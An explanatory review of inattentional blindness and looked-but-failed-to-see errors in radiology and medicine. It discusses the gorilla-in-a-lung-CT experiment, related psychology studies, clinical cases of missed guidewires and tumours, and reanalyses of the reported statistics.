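# Inattentional blindness and looked-but-failed-to-see errors in expert image readers

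## What it means to look at something and not notice it

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while attention is on another task. It affects image readers (people trained to interpret images, such as radiologists) as well as everyone else. In one experiment, 24 experienced radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, small round growths that can be early cancer. Twenty of them did not report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had put into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of radiologists' mistakes.

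The missed gorilla matters because radiologists may pass over tumours, or wires that surgeons left behind, in the same way. People who check an AI system's reading of a scan may make the same mistake, since they too are searching for what they expect to find.

### Reading a chest CT

A CT (computed tomography) scan is a stack of slices, each a flat picture of one cross-section of the body. The radiologist scrolls up and down through the stack and has to combine the slices into a single mental image of the region, according to *Volumetric image interpretation in radiology*. The scans in the gorilla experiment had 100 to 500 slices each. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) describes chest CTs with 1,000.

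Radiologists also choose a window setting, which determines what range of tissue densities the screen spreads across its shades of grey. On the lung setting, air-filled tissue is dark and a nodule is a small light spot, but so is a blood vessel in cross-section. Scrolling helps distinguish them, because a vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule soon disappears. This also makes a nodule easy to scroll past. Williams and Drew cite a calculation that nodules between 4 and 10 mm across take up 0.01% or less of the volume of a typical chest CT. They appear on only a handful of slices, so a given nodule is off the screen for most of the search.

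The radiologist's job also extends beyond the question that prompted the scan. An incidental finding is an abnormality other than the one the radiologist set out to look for. A lung nodule is the target in a search for cancer, but it is an incidental finding if the doctor ordered the scan to check for pneumonia. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists are typically expected to report such findings and that they train to detect them, sometimes with search routines designed for this purpose. Doctors disagree about how much to report, because many incidental findings need no action and mentioning them causes worry and extra care. But leaving out one that mattered is a common reason for malpractice suits. So a radiologist looking for nodules always has other possible findings in mind, such as pneumonia, but a gorilla is not among them.

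### Where the eyes point and where attention goes

Eyes move across a still image in jumps, separated by pauses of about a quarter of a second, called fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot. Researchers sort misses by dwell time, the total time the gaze rests on a region. In a search error, the gaze never lands on the abnormality. In a recognition error, it lands there only briefly. In a decision error, it stays long enough for the radiologist to take in the details, but the radiologist still doesn't report the abnormality. The cutoff between brief and long is a convention. Williams and Drew put it at one second, while Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, give half a second to a second, depending on the type of image.

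An eye tracker records where the eyes point, but not attention, meaning which part of the incoming picture the person is working on. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) illustrates the difference with a search for a T on a screen full of Ls. The functional visual field is the area around the point of gaze within which a person can identify a given target, and it shrinks when the target is small or the scene is cluttered. Suppose this area holds 17 letters. Even at 40 to 50 letters a second, the highest rate anyone would propose, a single fixation leaves time for only 8 to 12 of them. At 20 a second, which Wolfe and colleagues find more plausible for this task, it leaves time for four or five. The eyes can therefore move on before the person has identified a T that lies well inside the functional visual field. People do not feel this happening, and after looking at a spot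 for a quarter of a second they are likely to be convinced that they saw whatever was there.

### From overlapping films to the gorilla

Psychologists first studied this kind of selection with sound, in the 1950s, by playing a different stream of speech into each ear. Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen ran a visual version in 1975, which Simons and Chabris describe in *Gorillas in our midst* (1999). They used a half-silvered mirror to superimpose a film of a hand-slapping game on a film of three people passing a basketball. Viewers followed one game and pressed a button at each slap or pass while odd events occurred. In one, the hand players stopped and shook hands. Only one of 24 viewers mentioned the handshake unprompted, and three more did when asked. Half the viewers showed no sign of having seen any of four such events.

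In a later version, a woman with an open umbrella walked through the ball game for about four seconds. Six of the 28 viewers who had been given a task reported her, while people who watched without one always did. These results were well known among psychologists but had little influence. Simons recalls in *Failures of Awareness*, a Noba teaching text, that researchers dismissed them for decades because the overlapping, half-transparent films looked ghostly.

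Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who coined the term inattentional blindness, used a very simple display. Their participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, called the critical trial, an unexpected object appeared along with the cross, and the experimenters then asked whether the participants had seen anything else. On the next trial, participants did the same task knowing that something extra might appear (divided attention), and on the last they ignored the cross and looked for the object (full attention). The last trial shows that the object was visible all along.

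When the cross was at the point of gaze and the object slightly to one side, about 25% of people missed the object. When Mack and Rock swapped the positions, about 75% missed it, even though their eyes were pointed directly at it. This result clearly separates looking from attending. Simons and Chabris suggest that the effort of shifting attention to the cross may have suppressed whatever was at the centre of gaze.

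Still, seeing a flash that lasts a fifth of a second is very different from ordinary seeing. Simons and Chabris returned to the ball game and filmed it in two ways, once as superimposed transparent films and once with a single camera and solid actors. Viewers counted the passes of the team in white or the team in black. Partway through the 75-second film, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked across for five seconds. Of the 192 viewers in the analysis, 46% missed her. The share was 58% for the transparent films and 33% for the solid version, so transparency alone does not explain the misses. A harder counting task also raised the share of misses, from 36% to 55%.

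The famous scene in which the gorilla stops, faces the camera and thumps its chest was an extra condition with 12 viewers, six of whom missed it. "Half of viewers miss the gorilla" is a fair summary of the whole experiment, but for that scene it rests on only 12 people. Simons and Chabris did not track eye movements. They inferred that people had looked near the gorilla because it crossed the path of the ball or of a player handling it. Simons later wrote in Smithsonian Magazine that some people looked right at the gorilla and did not see it. According to Noba, nearly 90% of people believe they would notice it.

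### The attentional set

Of the viewers who followed the players in black, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those who followed the players in white. The choice of team made little difference to whether viewers noticed the umbrella woman, whose pale clothes matched neither team.

Steven Most and colleagues (2001), in *How not to be seen*, turned this observation into a controlled experiment. Participants watched black and white shapes move around a computer screen, tracking one colour and ignoring the other. Then an extra shape crossed the display. People tracking black noticed a dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the reverse was true for people tracking white. The shapes were the same in both cases, so the difference had to come from the participants' attentional set, which is the features and kinds of object a person is currently prepared to notice.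 About 30% of participants missed even a bright red cross that was on the screen for five seconds and was the only coloured thing there.

The results with grey shapes don't show whether people pick up what resembles the attended items or screen out what resembles the ignored ones, because dark grey is both closer to black and further from white. Simons and Chabris raised the same doubt about their gorilla study. Under either explanation, a radiologist searching for small light spots should be worse at noticing something large and dark. Waite and colleagues describe this as a drawback of skill, since experts direct their gaze to the relevant areas and skip much of the rest, which makes them efficient but can also make them miss the unexpected.

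### Looked but failed to see

Wolfe and colleagues trace the other term, "looked but failed to see", to research on road collisions, and cite a 1980 paper by B. L. Hills on vision in driving. It describes cases where a driver insists after a collision that he looked in the right direction but did not see, for example, a motorcycle in plain view. White, in *Sorry, Mate, I Didn't See You*, a conference paper from South Australia's transport department, relays an estimate from British crash investigations of 1970 to 1974 that such errors made up about 10% of all driver errors. (White's own summary gives the figure as 10% of crashes, which is a different quantity.) White proposed that many of these crashes are inattentional blindness and called the argument suggestive rather than conclusive. That seems right, because the evidence relies heavily on what drivers say afterwards. Brown (2002), in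 *A review of the 'looked but failed to see' accident causation factor*, called for research into how often drivers at fault use the phrase as an excuse and how often police officers use it by default.

Wolfe and colleagues extend the term "looked-but-failed-to-see error" well beyond driving, to any failure to respond to a clearly visible item, whether or not the person expected it. These errors include inattentional blindness, typos missed in proofreading, and failures to find a T among Ls, which occur on 5 to 10% of trials even though people are searching for nothing else. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require a record of where the person looked.

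Two other kinds of miss come up often in radiology. Satisfaction of search means missing a further abnormality after finding one. Some researchers now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", because it is doubtful that stopping early fully explains these misses. The prevalence effect means that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Neither counts as inattentional blindness, because in both cases people may know that the thing they miss could be there.

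### What counts as a test

Researchers have not always kept these categories apart. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that many of them do not clearly show inattentional blindness. They set three conditions for a true test:

1. The object must be entirely unexpected.
2. The main task must not require people to detect it.
3. The study must measure noticing directly, either by asking or by recording an action that leaves no doubt.

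The first condition rules out a study in which participants counted how often a surgical instrument was used and then could not say how many swabs remained at the site, because they probably expected swabs. The second is hard to apply to radiology. If the instructions are to look for a fracture and report anything else unusual, then noticing other abnormalities is part of the task, and Hults and colleagues would not call a miss a clear case of inattentional blindness. A radiologist's standing duty to report incidental findings amounts to much the same instruction. On a strict reading, a radiologist who overlooks a tumour while checking for pneumonia has made a looked-but-failed-to-see error, but it is uncertain whether the error counts as inattentional blindness.

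Hults and colleagues argue that what a miss is called matters for prevention, though it makes no difference to the patient. Tests of working memory and attentional control predict how well people do when they deliberately attend to several things, but a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little evidence that they predict who will notice a truly unexpected object. If they don't, hospitals cannot get rid of these misses by hiring people with better attention.

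The first condition also limits each participant to one critical trial. Once people have spotted a gorilla, or an experimenter has asked whether they saw anything odd, they keep some attention free for the next surprise, and every later trial measures divided attention. In Neisser and Becklen's study, viewers who caught one strange event were more likely to catch the following ones. One experiment hid a gorilla in three different radiographs, but for anyone who spotted the first, the other two no longer tested inattentional blindness. Because each person contributes only one yes-or-no result, small samples give imprecise estimates. If six of 12 viewers miss the object, a standard 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about a quarter to three quarters.

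A lone yes or no is also a weak measure because it mixes discriminability with criterion. Discriminability is how well a person's responses separate "present" from "absent", and the criterion is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. Imagine two radiologists with equal discriminability, one who flags anything faintly suspicious and one who waits until she is sure. The first detects a larger share of the diseased cases (higher sensitivity) but raises more false alarms. A researcher who knew only how many tumours each had missed would wrongly conclude that the first was better at telling diseased images from healthy ones. To separate discriminability from criterion, the researcher would also need to count false alarms on images without disease. The distinction matters for the prevalence effect, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to a shift in criterion. On their account,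 people are as able as before to detect a rare target but less willing to report it.

Simons and Chabris could not measure false alarms because every version of their film contained an unexpected event. A viewer who glimpsed something dark but thought it not worth mentioning would look the same in their data as one who saw nothing. To guard against this, they asked four increasingly specific questions, the last being whether the viewer had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Only one person who had not mentioned the event at the first question reported it at a later one. Reticence is therefore an unlikely explanation for the failures to report it, but some viewers may still have had a faint impression of the event. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, describes newer work that finds evidence of some awareness even in people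 who do not knowingly see the object.

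## Experiments with objects planted in medical images

Experimenters who plant an object in a scan know exactly where it is, can make it as obvious as they like, and can choose something that no image reader would expect. When a radiologist overlooks a real tumour, by contrast, people can usually argue that it was faint or that nobody could have been sure of it at the time. The drawback of planted objects is that they often have nothing to do with medicine.

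### The gorilla in the lung scan

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe described their experiment with the gorilla and the 24 radiologists in *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013). The radiologists had up to three minutes to search each of five chest CTs, and each scan contained about ten nodules.

The first four scans contained nothing odd. The fifth had 239 slices, and Drew and colleagues had inserted a picture of a gorilla into five consecutive ones. They faded it in and out so that it would not appear suddenly as the radiologist scrolled. Hughes (2013), in *When Experts Go Blind*, reports that the gorilla was at half strength on the first slice, three quarters on the second and full strength on the third, then faded over the last two.

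Afterwards the experimenters asked the radiologists whether the last trial had seemed any different, then whether they had noticed anything unusual on it, and finally whether they had seen a gorilla, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*. The 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had scrolled past it more than four times on average. All of them saw it when the experimenters showed them the image again. In a separate check of its visibility, 88% of responses were correct. The gorilla was therefore easy enough to see for people who had a reason to look for it, as Mack and Rock's full-attention trial had established for their flashed objects.

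Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed the gorilla. With a group this small, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 93%, which is enough to conclude that most radiologists would miss the gorilla under these conditions, but not whether the true share is nearer two thirds or nine tenths. The radiologists also missed 45% of the nodules they were searching for, and it is fairer to compare the 83% with that miss rate than with perfect performance.

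Drew and colleagues then gave the task to 25 people with no medical training. These people found 12% of the nodules, and none of them noticed the gorilla. Four radiologists noticed and no untrained person did, which makes it tempting to conclude that expertise helped a little. The reported p-value was .0497. (A p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two groups were really equally likely to notice, and by convention researchers call a result significant when it falls below .05.)

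The exact test is easy to redo. If training made no difference, the four people who noticed would be a random four of the 49 participants. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people out of n, the chance that all four would be radiologists is

C(24, 4) / C(49, 4) = 10,626 / 211,876 ≈ .0502

This is just over the threshold, at .0502, instead of just under it, at .0497. The comparison can support little when such a trivial difference moves it across the threshold. If only three radiologists had noticed, the same calculation would give .11. Hults and colleagues concluded that the experiment gives no clear evidence on whether expertise affects noticing, and that seems right. Results from other fields are also inconclusive. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies and found a small advantage for experts that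 could easily be due to chance. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) found that fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in a print more often than novices did.

### Who looked at the gorilla

Of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla, 12 had looked at it, for an average of 547 milliseconds, or about two fixations. The 95% interval for that proportion is roughly 39% to 78%, so the experiment doesn't establish that most radiologists who miss such an object will have looked at it.

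A more informative figure is the miss rate among radiologists who looked at the gorilla, which was at least 75%. Twelve looked at it but did not report it. If all four who noticed it had also looked straight at it, then 12 of the 16 who looked missed it. If any of the four noticed it only in their peripheral vision, the rate is higher.

The other eight radiologists who missed the gorilla never looked at it, so their misses are search errors. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* nevertheless treats most of the 20 misses as recognition errors, because the radiologists fixated on the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds. This average seems to include the eight who never looked, since the 12 who did averaged 547 milliseconds, and 12 × 547 / 20 is about 328. It would be more accurate to count eight search errors and 12 misses by radiologists who looked at the gorilla.

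Even those 12 radiologists may not all have made recognition errors. Half a second is the lower of the usual cutoffs between brief and long looks, so some of them probably looked long enough for their misses to count as decision errors under that rule. The review considers decision errors very unlikely here, and it is hard to imagine a radiologist recognising a gorilla and deciding not to report it. But a few may have noticed a dark shape and dismissed it as a flaw in the image, which dwell time can't rule out.

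The radiologists who missed the gorilla spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the five slices that contained it, more than the 3.8 seconds those slices would have received if three minutes had been spread evenly over all 239 slices. They looked at the gorilla itself for only about 6% of the 5.8 seconds.

Later accounts often overstate the gaze result. Drew told Hughes that most of the radiologists looked directly at the gorilla "for extended periods of time", but they looked at it for half a second. Burti, Zotti and Banzato (2024), in *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, write that all the radiologists looked at it, and that it was ten times the size of a nodule, when it was 48 times the size. In an NPR radio story quoted by Gizmodo, Alix Spiegel said the reason the radiologists missed the gorilla was not that their eyes failed to fall on it, but for eight of them it was. Even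 the milder claim that radiologists almost always fixated on or near the gorilla overstates the result, which was 12 out of 20.

Getting radiologists to cover more of the scan might have helped the eight who never looked at the gorilla, but it would not have helped the 12 who looked at it without noticing it.

### Size, colour and a nodule nearby

The gorilla was 48 times the size of a nodule by volume. An object with 48 times the volume of another of the same shape is only about 3.6 times as wide, since the cube root of 48 is about 3.6. The Association for Psychological Science compares the gorilla's size to that of a box of matches. On the screen it covered a small visual angle, or part of the field of view, so it could have been outside the functional visual field of a radiologist looking at another part of the slice.

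The object's small size may well explain why some of the eight never looked at it. It doesn't explain why the other 12 looked at it and missed it, and the radiologists found many nodules that were even smaller. But small errors in the eye tracker's estimate of where a person is looking matter more when the object is small, so the division into 12 and eight may not be exact.

The gorilla was also dark, while nodules are light on the lung setting. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* attributes the radiologists' failure to this mismatch, because they were guiding their attention by the colour and shape of nodules. The finding still holds, but the 83% figure is for an object that differed from the target in brightness, shape and size, which limits how far it applies. More radiologists might have noticed a pale gorilla, and more still might have noticed one that was both pale and round.

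A third concern is that Drew and colleagues placed the gorilla close to a real nodule on the same slice. The nodule could have drawn attention away from the gorilla, or radiologists who found it could have felt that they were finished there (satisfaction of search). But each scan contained about ten nodules, so finding one was no reason to stop looking. The untrained participants also found so few nodules that most of them probably missed this one, yet none of them noticed the gorilla. Neither fact is decisive, since the untrained participants were struggling with the whole task and may have missed the gorilla for other reasons. Comparing the radiologists who marked the nearby nodule with those who didn't would be a more direct test, but it couldn't settle much because only four radiologists noticed the gorilla.

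Hults and colleagues also point out that Drew and colleagues asked three questions to determine who had noticed the gorilla, but did not specify which answers counted. A radiologist could have said that the last scan seemed different without having seen a gorilla, or said yes to the third question only because it mentioned one. If any yes counted, fewer than the four radiologists reported may have recognised the gorilla, but if only those who mentioned it before the third question counted, more than four may have. Hults and colleagues list no other problem with the experiment, although they list at least two for every other radiology study in their review.

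Hughes objected to the alarm the experiment caused, not to the experiment. She argued that radiologists are useful because they focus so narrowly, and that if more had noticed the gorilla, they would have been concentrating less on finding cancer and might have missed more nodules. This is plausible but still a guess. One could test it by comparing the nodule scores of people who noticed the gorilla with those of people who didn't, but four noticers are again too few.

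### The missing collarbone

Years before the gorilla study, radiologists failed to notice on a chest film that a patient's left collarbone (clavicle) was absent. The result comes from the work of E. J. Potchen and is mostly reported second-hand. Potchen (2000), in *Measuring performance in chest radiography*, describes a standard set of 60 chest films that he and his colleagues showed to 162 participants. Garzione (2007), in *How Do We Think?*, a column for physical therapists, relays the collarbone result from Jerome Groopman's book *How Doctors Think*. The 60 films in Garzione's account are probably the same set or a version of it.

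In Garzione's account, 100 certified radiologists reviewed the films, some of which appeared twice, and answered the question "is this film normal?" About 60% of them did not notice the missing collarbone. When the radiologists were told that the films came from annual physical examinations, 58% missed it, compared with 17% when they were told that the purpose was to find cancer. Garzione does not say how many radiologists received each explanation, so we cannot calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

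Taken at face value, the difference is large, and it is the opposite of what a simple reading of the gorilla experiment would predict. On that reading, radiologists looking for cancer should be worse at noticing a missing bone, because their task seems narrower than deciding whether a film is normal. They may have done better because cancer can spread to bone, so a search for cancer includes a check of the bones. They may also have become less willing to call a film normal once they knew that somebody suspected something serious. In that case their criterion would have shifted, and they would also have raised more false alarms on healthy films.

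The missing collarbone also differs from the gorilla in two ways. It was an absent bone, not an added object, and noticing it was part of the task because a missing bone makes a film abnormal. By Hults and colleagues' conditions, failing to notice it is a looked-but-failed-to-see error and not a clear case of inattentional blindness.

### Chiropractic students and pelvic films

In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Sannes, Chaibi and McCarthy (2018) used the gorilla test on students whose training fell between that of Drew's radiologists and his untrained participants. The 51 chiropractic students at the University of South Wales, 25 in their second year and 26 in their fourth and final year, were all familiar with pelvic X-rays. They sat together in a dimmed room and saw 20 pelvic films on a projection screen for 30 seconds each. For each film, they wrote down whether there were any findings and,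 if so, what they were.

Sannes and colleagues placed a gorilla near a phlebolith, a small calcified spot in a vein, in three of the films. The gorilla appeared at 50%, 75% and 100% density, and it stood out more clearly at higher densities. The rows of seats were 1.7 to 7.3 metres from the screen, so the gorilla looked about four times as wide from the front row as from the back.

The table shows how many students in each group reported it. The last column leaves out the six fourth-year students who said they had heard of Drew's experiment.

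| Density of gorilla | Second year | Fourth year | Fourth year, had not heard of Drew's gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 25 | 3 of 26 | 2 of 20 |
| 75% | 1 of 25 | 9 of 26 | 4 of 20 |
| 100% | 1 of 25 | 9 of 26 | 4 of 20 |

For the two clearer gorillas, the difference between the years was significant (p = .006), but it was no longer significant once Sannes and colleagues left out everyone who knew of Drew's experiment (p = .11). They report that 82% of the remaining fourth-year students missed the gorilla, but 16 out of 20 is 80%. Hults and colleagues give nine out of 26 as 24.6%, but it is 34.6%.

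Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the results for the students who dropped out of the comparison. Five of the six fourth-year students who knew of Drew's gorilla spotted the clearer gorillas, compared with four of the 20 who didn't know of it (exact test, p ≈ .01). Sannes and colleagues report no significant correlation with having heard of the experiment, and Hults and colleagues repeat this. But the test behind that statement compares how many students in each year had heard of Drew's gorilla, which was two of the 25 second-year students and six of the 26 fourth-year students. It doesn't test whether students who had heard of it were more likely to notice a gorilla.

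The gorilla was evidently not wholly unexpected to students who had heard of Drew's experiment. Hults and colleagues add that the students had the questionnaire from the start, with the question about the experiment at the end, so anyone who read ahead would have been warned. The better estimate therefore comes from the 43 students in both years who had not heard of the experiment. Thirty-eight of them (88%) missed even the clearest gorilla.

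This is close to Drew's 83%, but the two figures measure somewhat different things. The students saw three gorillas, and Sannes and colleagues do not report which came first, so the miss rate for a first, unexpected gorilla is unknown. Every student who found the 75% gorilla also found the 100% one, as one would expect if the first discovery put them on the alert. No one asked the students directly whether they had seen a gorilla, and most wrote down a single finding even for films that had several, so a student could have seen the gorilla and not listed it.

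### The anaesthetists' survey

By far the largest of these experiments is an online survey of anaesthetists and trainee anaesthetists, who look at chest X-rays but are not radiologists. In *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology*, De Cassai, Negro and colleagues (2021) gave them five imaginary patients about to have minor surgery, each with a medical history, a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and blood tests. Respondents chose an anaesthetic for each patient and noted anything remarkable. The fifth patient's X-ray had a gorilla's face inside the heart's shadow. Of the 699 respondents, 34 noticed it.

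That is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 6.7%. The scoring was lenient, because it counted respondents as having noticed even if they named the wrong animal or merely called the heart's shadow abnormal. To check that the gorilla was visible, De Cassai and colleagues had shown the image to 20 trainees and made the gorilla gradually less transparent until all of them reported it. They then confirmed with 20 others that it was clear on phone screens.

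The survey is weak evidence that 95% of anaesthetists would look at such an X-ray and fail to notice the gorilla, because nothing shows that the participants looked at it. All five cases used the same normal X-ray, with a gorilla added in the fifth. Anyone who recognised the X-ray by the third or fourth case had good reason to skip it in the fifth. Everyone in a trial run finished the survey in under five minutes, which leaves less than a minute on average for each patient's history, X-ray, heart recording, blood tests and questions.

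De Cassai and colleagues concede that they did not control how long people looked at the image. They argue that people mostly notice an unexpected object within the first 1.5 seconds or not at all, but this addresses the problem only if respondents looked at the X-ray for at least that long. The researchers also recruited through Facebook groups and invited people to pass the survey on, so they could not tell how many had seen the invitation or how seriously respondents took the survey. The interval is narrow because there were many respondents, and it does not account for any of these problems.

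The survey may realistically show how people check routine material when the last four examples were fine. Such checking is a real risk in a hospital, but it differs from what happened to the 12 radiologists in Drew's experiment, whose gaze demonstrably rested on the gorilla.

### Odd sentences in written reports

*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* reports that several radiologists have objected that a gorilla is a poor stand-in for an incidental finding, because gorillas do not occur in lungs. Planting both an absurd item and a plausible one is one way to test whether this matters. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) did this in *Don't blink*, with text instead of images.

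Kates and colleagues studied 90 doctors in internal, emergency and family medicine, most of them still in training. These doctors rely more on radiologists' reports than on the scans themselves. Each doctor was given four radiology reports and had three minutes per report to read it, describe any abnormalities, rate how serious they were and suggest what to do next. The researchers had added a stray sentence to the body of one report, between two remarks about the patient's bones. They randomly assigned 44 doctors to see a line from the television series *Doctor Who* ("Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead"). The other 46 saw a sentence saying that the pupils were equal, round and reactive to light, a normal eye examination result that does not belong in a report on a body scan.

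Of those who got the television line, 33 (75%) marked or mentioned it, compared with 10 (22%) of those who got the eye examination. The odds of detection were 10.8 times as high for the television line (95% interval 4.1 to 28.7). (The methods section and the table of the two sentences label the versions in opposite ways, but the percentages are correct only with the table's labels.) People in a pilot test found the inserted sentence easily when they knew there was one.

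If these figures measure noticing, experiments like Drew's underestimate how often people miss unexpected objects, because a gorilla is absurd and even more people would miss something that looks roughly as if it belongs. Most's experiments found a somewhat different pattern, in which objects were easier to notice when they resembled the shapes people were attending to. But those people were also ignoring a second set of shapes, while the doctors were trying to read everything, and a sentence in ordinary medical language had nothing to make it stand out from the rest.

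But these figures may not measure how many doctors noticed the sentences. Kates and colleagues never asked the doctors whether they had seen anything strange. They counted a sentence as detected if the doctor underlined it, circled it, copied it out or commented on it, and they acknowledge that some doctors may have noticed it without doing any of these. This problem is worse for the eye examination than for the television line. Doctors were asked on the form for abnormalities, and normal pupils are not an abnormality, so a doctor could have read the sentence, taken it for a harmless dictation error and left it unmarked. A threat of death in the middle of a paragraph about bones is much harder to pass over without comment, and one participant wrote "ha, ha, ha" beside it and drew a smiley face.

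The gap between 75% and 22% could come from differences in what the doctors saw, what they thought worth writing down, or both. Only one of the 90 said they would contact the radiology department about the stray sentence.

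## Real disease missed in clinical records and in experiments

Real hospital scans sometimes contain objects that nobody expected. To put a catheter (a thin tube) into a large vein, a doctor usually threads in a guidewire, slides the catheter along it and then pulls the wire out, but occasionally the wire stays in. Hults and colleagues cite a case that Lum and colleagues described in 2005, in which radiologists, emergency physicians and intensive care doctors all missed a guidewire on a patient's chest X-rays and CT scans. *Unsuspected retained 60-cm intravenous guidewire* (2006) describes another wire, which stayed in a patient for 150 days before doctors removed it.

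Pinciroli and Fumagalli (2015), in *The unexpected epidural*, describe a 53-year-old woman who had carried a 15 cm piece of wire-reinforced catheter in her back for 12 years. Doctors had placed the catheter near her spine during a pregnancy to relieve severe rib pain, and it had probably snapped when someone pulled it out after the birth. At a check-up after bowel surgery, a surgeon saw a thread of metal on her X-ray and suspected that the operating team had left a sponge inside her. The team checked her X-rays from before the operation and found the metal on every one that covered that part of her body.

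Pinciroli and Fumagalli discuss X-rays and CT scans from the last three of the 12 years, when the woman kept returning with an inflamed bowel. The doctors who read them were looking for an abscess, bleeding or a perforation, and missed the metal. The surgeon who finally saw it was checking on an operation, and a forgotten sponge is a known danger of surgery. Pinciroli and Fumagalli attribute the misses to inattentional blindness. The surgeon's different purpose fits that explanation, though the surgeon may simply have been more observant.

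Another case that Hults and colleagues cite involved direct examination of a patient's eye. Twelve eye specialists examined a man with a dark spot on the white of his left eye, and his notes included a request to rule out malignant melanoma. The spot was a piece of metal from an injury ten years earlier. Eleven of the 12 failed to notice that the iris of the injured eye had turned browner than the other, a classic sign of iron poisoning the tissue, which can cause blindness. The man had noticed the change but thought it irrelevant.

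### Hundreds of delayed diagnoses

Single cases show that such misses happen, but not their usual causes. Kim and Mansfield (2014) reviewed records of many delayed diagnoses in *Fool me twice*. An earlier conference version, covered in the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, included 656 examinations from July 2002 to January 2010. Just over half of the initial misses were on plain X-rays and nearly a third on CT. In 196 cases (30%), radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination.

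Kim and Mansfield assigned causes to the misses and counted 1,279 errors, nearly two per examination. According to Hults and colleagues, about 42% of the errors were "underreading", which means missing the finding, and 82% of the cases included an error of this kind. The two percentages appear to describe the same errors, since 42% of 1,279 errors and 82% of 656 cases both come to about 537. The second is more useful because it measures how often failing to see the finding contributed to these delayed diagnoses. There was usually another cause too, such as satisfaction of search or faulty reasoning.

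A collection of delayed diagnoses can't show how often radiologists miss things, because it leaves out both the cases they read correctly and the abnormalities nobody ever found. In Orenstein's *The Gorilla in the Room*, radiologist Michael Bruno puts the everyday error rate at 3 to 4% and says it has barely changed since the 1940s. He agrees that the main mistake is failing to see abnormalities, often ones that are conspicuous in retrospect.

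### What a record leaves out

A clinical record contains what the radiologist reported, but it rarely shows where the radiologist looked or what they saw and chose to leave out. Hults and colleagues mention a study in which only about 25% of the original CT reports noted that the patient had an extra rib. Some radiologists surely overlooked the rib, but others may have seen it and left it out as a harmless variation. The same uncertainty applies to the eye specialists. Some of the 11 doctors who said nothing about the patient's darkened iris could have noticed it and dismissed it, as the patient himself did.

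Doctors can also see something and misread it. In *An endless line on the chest radiograph*, Lee, Lau and Stuckey describe a 40-year-old man whose notes said that a catheter had been successfully placed in the femoral vein in his groin. Anyone who then read his chest X-ray had little reason to suspect a stray guidewire, and could have seen a long thin line and mistaken it for a lead lying on top of him. That would be an error of interpretation, which training people to look harder would not prevent.

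Hindsight is a separate difficulty, because people who know where a wire is can't easily judge how visible it was to someone who didn't. Brady, a radiologist, warns that missing an abnormality that is visible in retrospect is not always an error, and that the experts who decide such questions may be open to challenge. Pinciroli and Fumagalli concede that the tip of a broken epidural catheter can be hard to see on a scan. Their argument would be stronger if someone had shown the old X-rays to other radiologists and asked them to find anything unusual.

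Hults and colleagues describe a comparison of this sort that Garg and colleagues made in 2022, using MRI scans from 60 patients who had bled into the brain and were known to have a particular kind of lesion. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed the presence of lesions in 21 patients (35%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 48%), six of whom had more than one. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients, and so missed 7.5%.

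Most of the lesions were therefore visible to someone looking for them. But the instruction may have made the two radiologists more willing to call a doubtful spot a lesion. Since every patient in this comparison had a lesion, a radiologist who said yes too readily would still have scored well. The neuroradiologists doing routine readings may also have seen some lesions without mentioning them.

### A breast mass in a search for lung nodules

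*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that avoids much of this uncertainty. The team, which included Trafton Drew, who led the gorilla study, tested whether radiologists would also miss something relevant to their work. There was reason to expect them to do better than with the gorilla, because people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are attending to, and because radiologists have strong medical and legal reasons to notice a tumour.

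Fifty radiologists, about half of them still in training, searched a practice scan and then six chest CTs. The researchers asked them to click on every lung nodule at least 3 mm across and said nothing about other abnormalities. Three of the six scans were normal and three contained nodules. The last scan, from one researcher's clinical practice, contained 11 nodules, swollen lymph nodes (lymphadenopathy) and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. The mass appeared on 17 of the 66 slices and was about 30 times as wide as the smallest nodules.

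After the last scan, the radiologists answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the scan had seemed different, whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings, whether it showed signs of breast cancer, and whether it showed signs of swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 (66%, 95% interval about 52% to 78%) did not report the breast cancer, and 15 (30%, 95% interval about 19% to 44%) did not report the lymph nodes. The radiologists also missed an average of 42% of the nodules they were searching for.

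The tumour was missed by 66% of 50 radiologists and the gorilla by 83% of 24. With samples this small, chance could easily produce a gap of that size (exact test, p > .1), so the tumour experiment doesn't show that a tumour is easier to notice than a gorilla. It does show that the effect doesn't require something as absurd as a gorilla.

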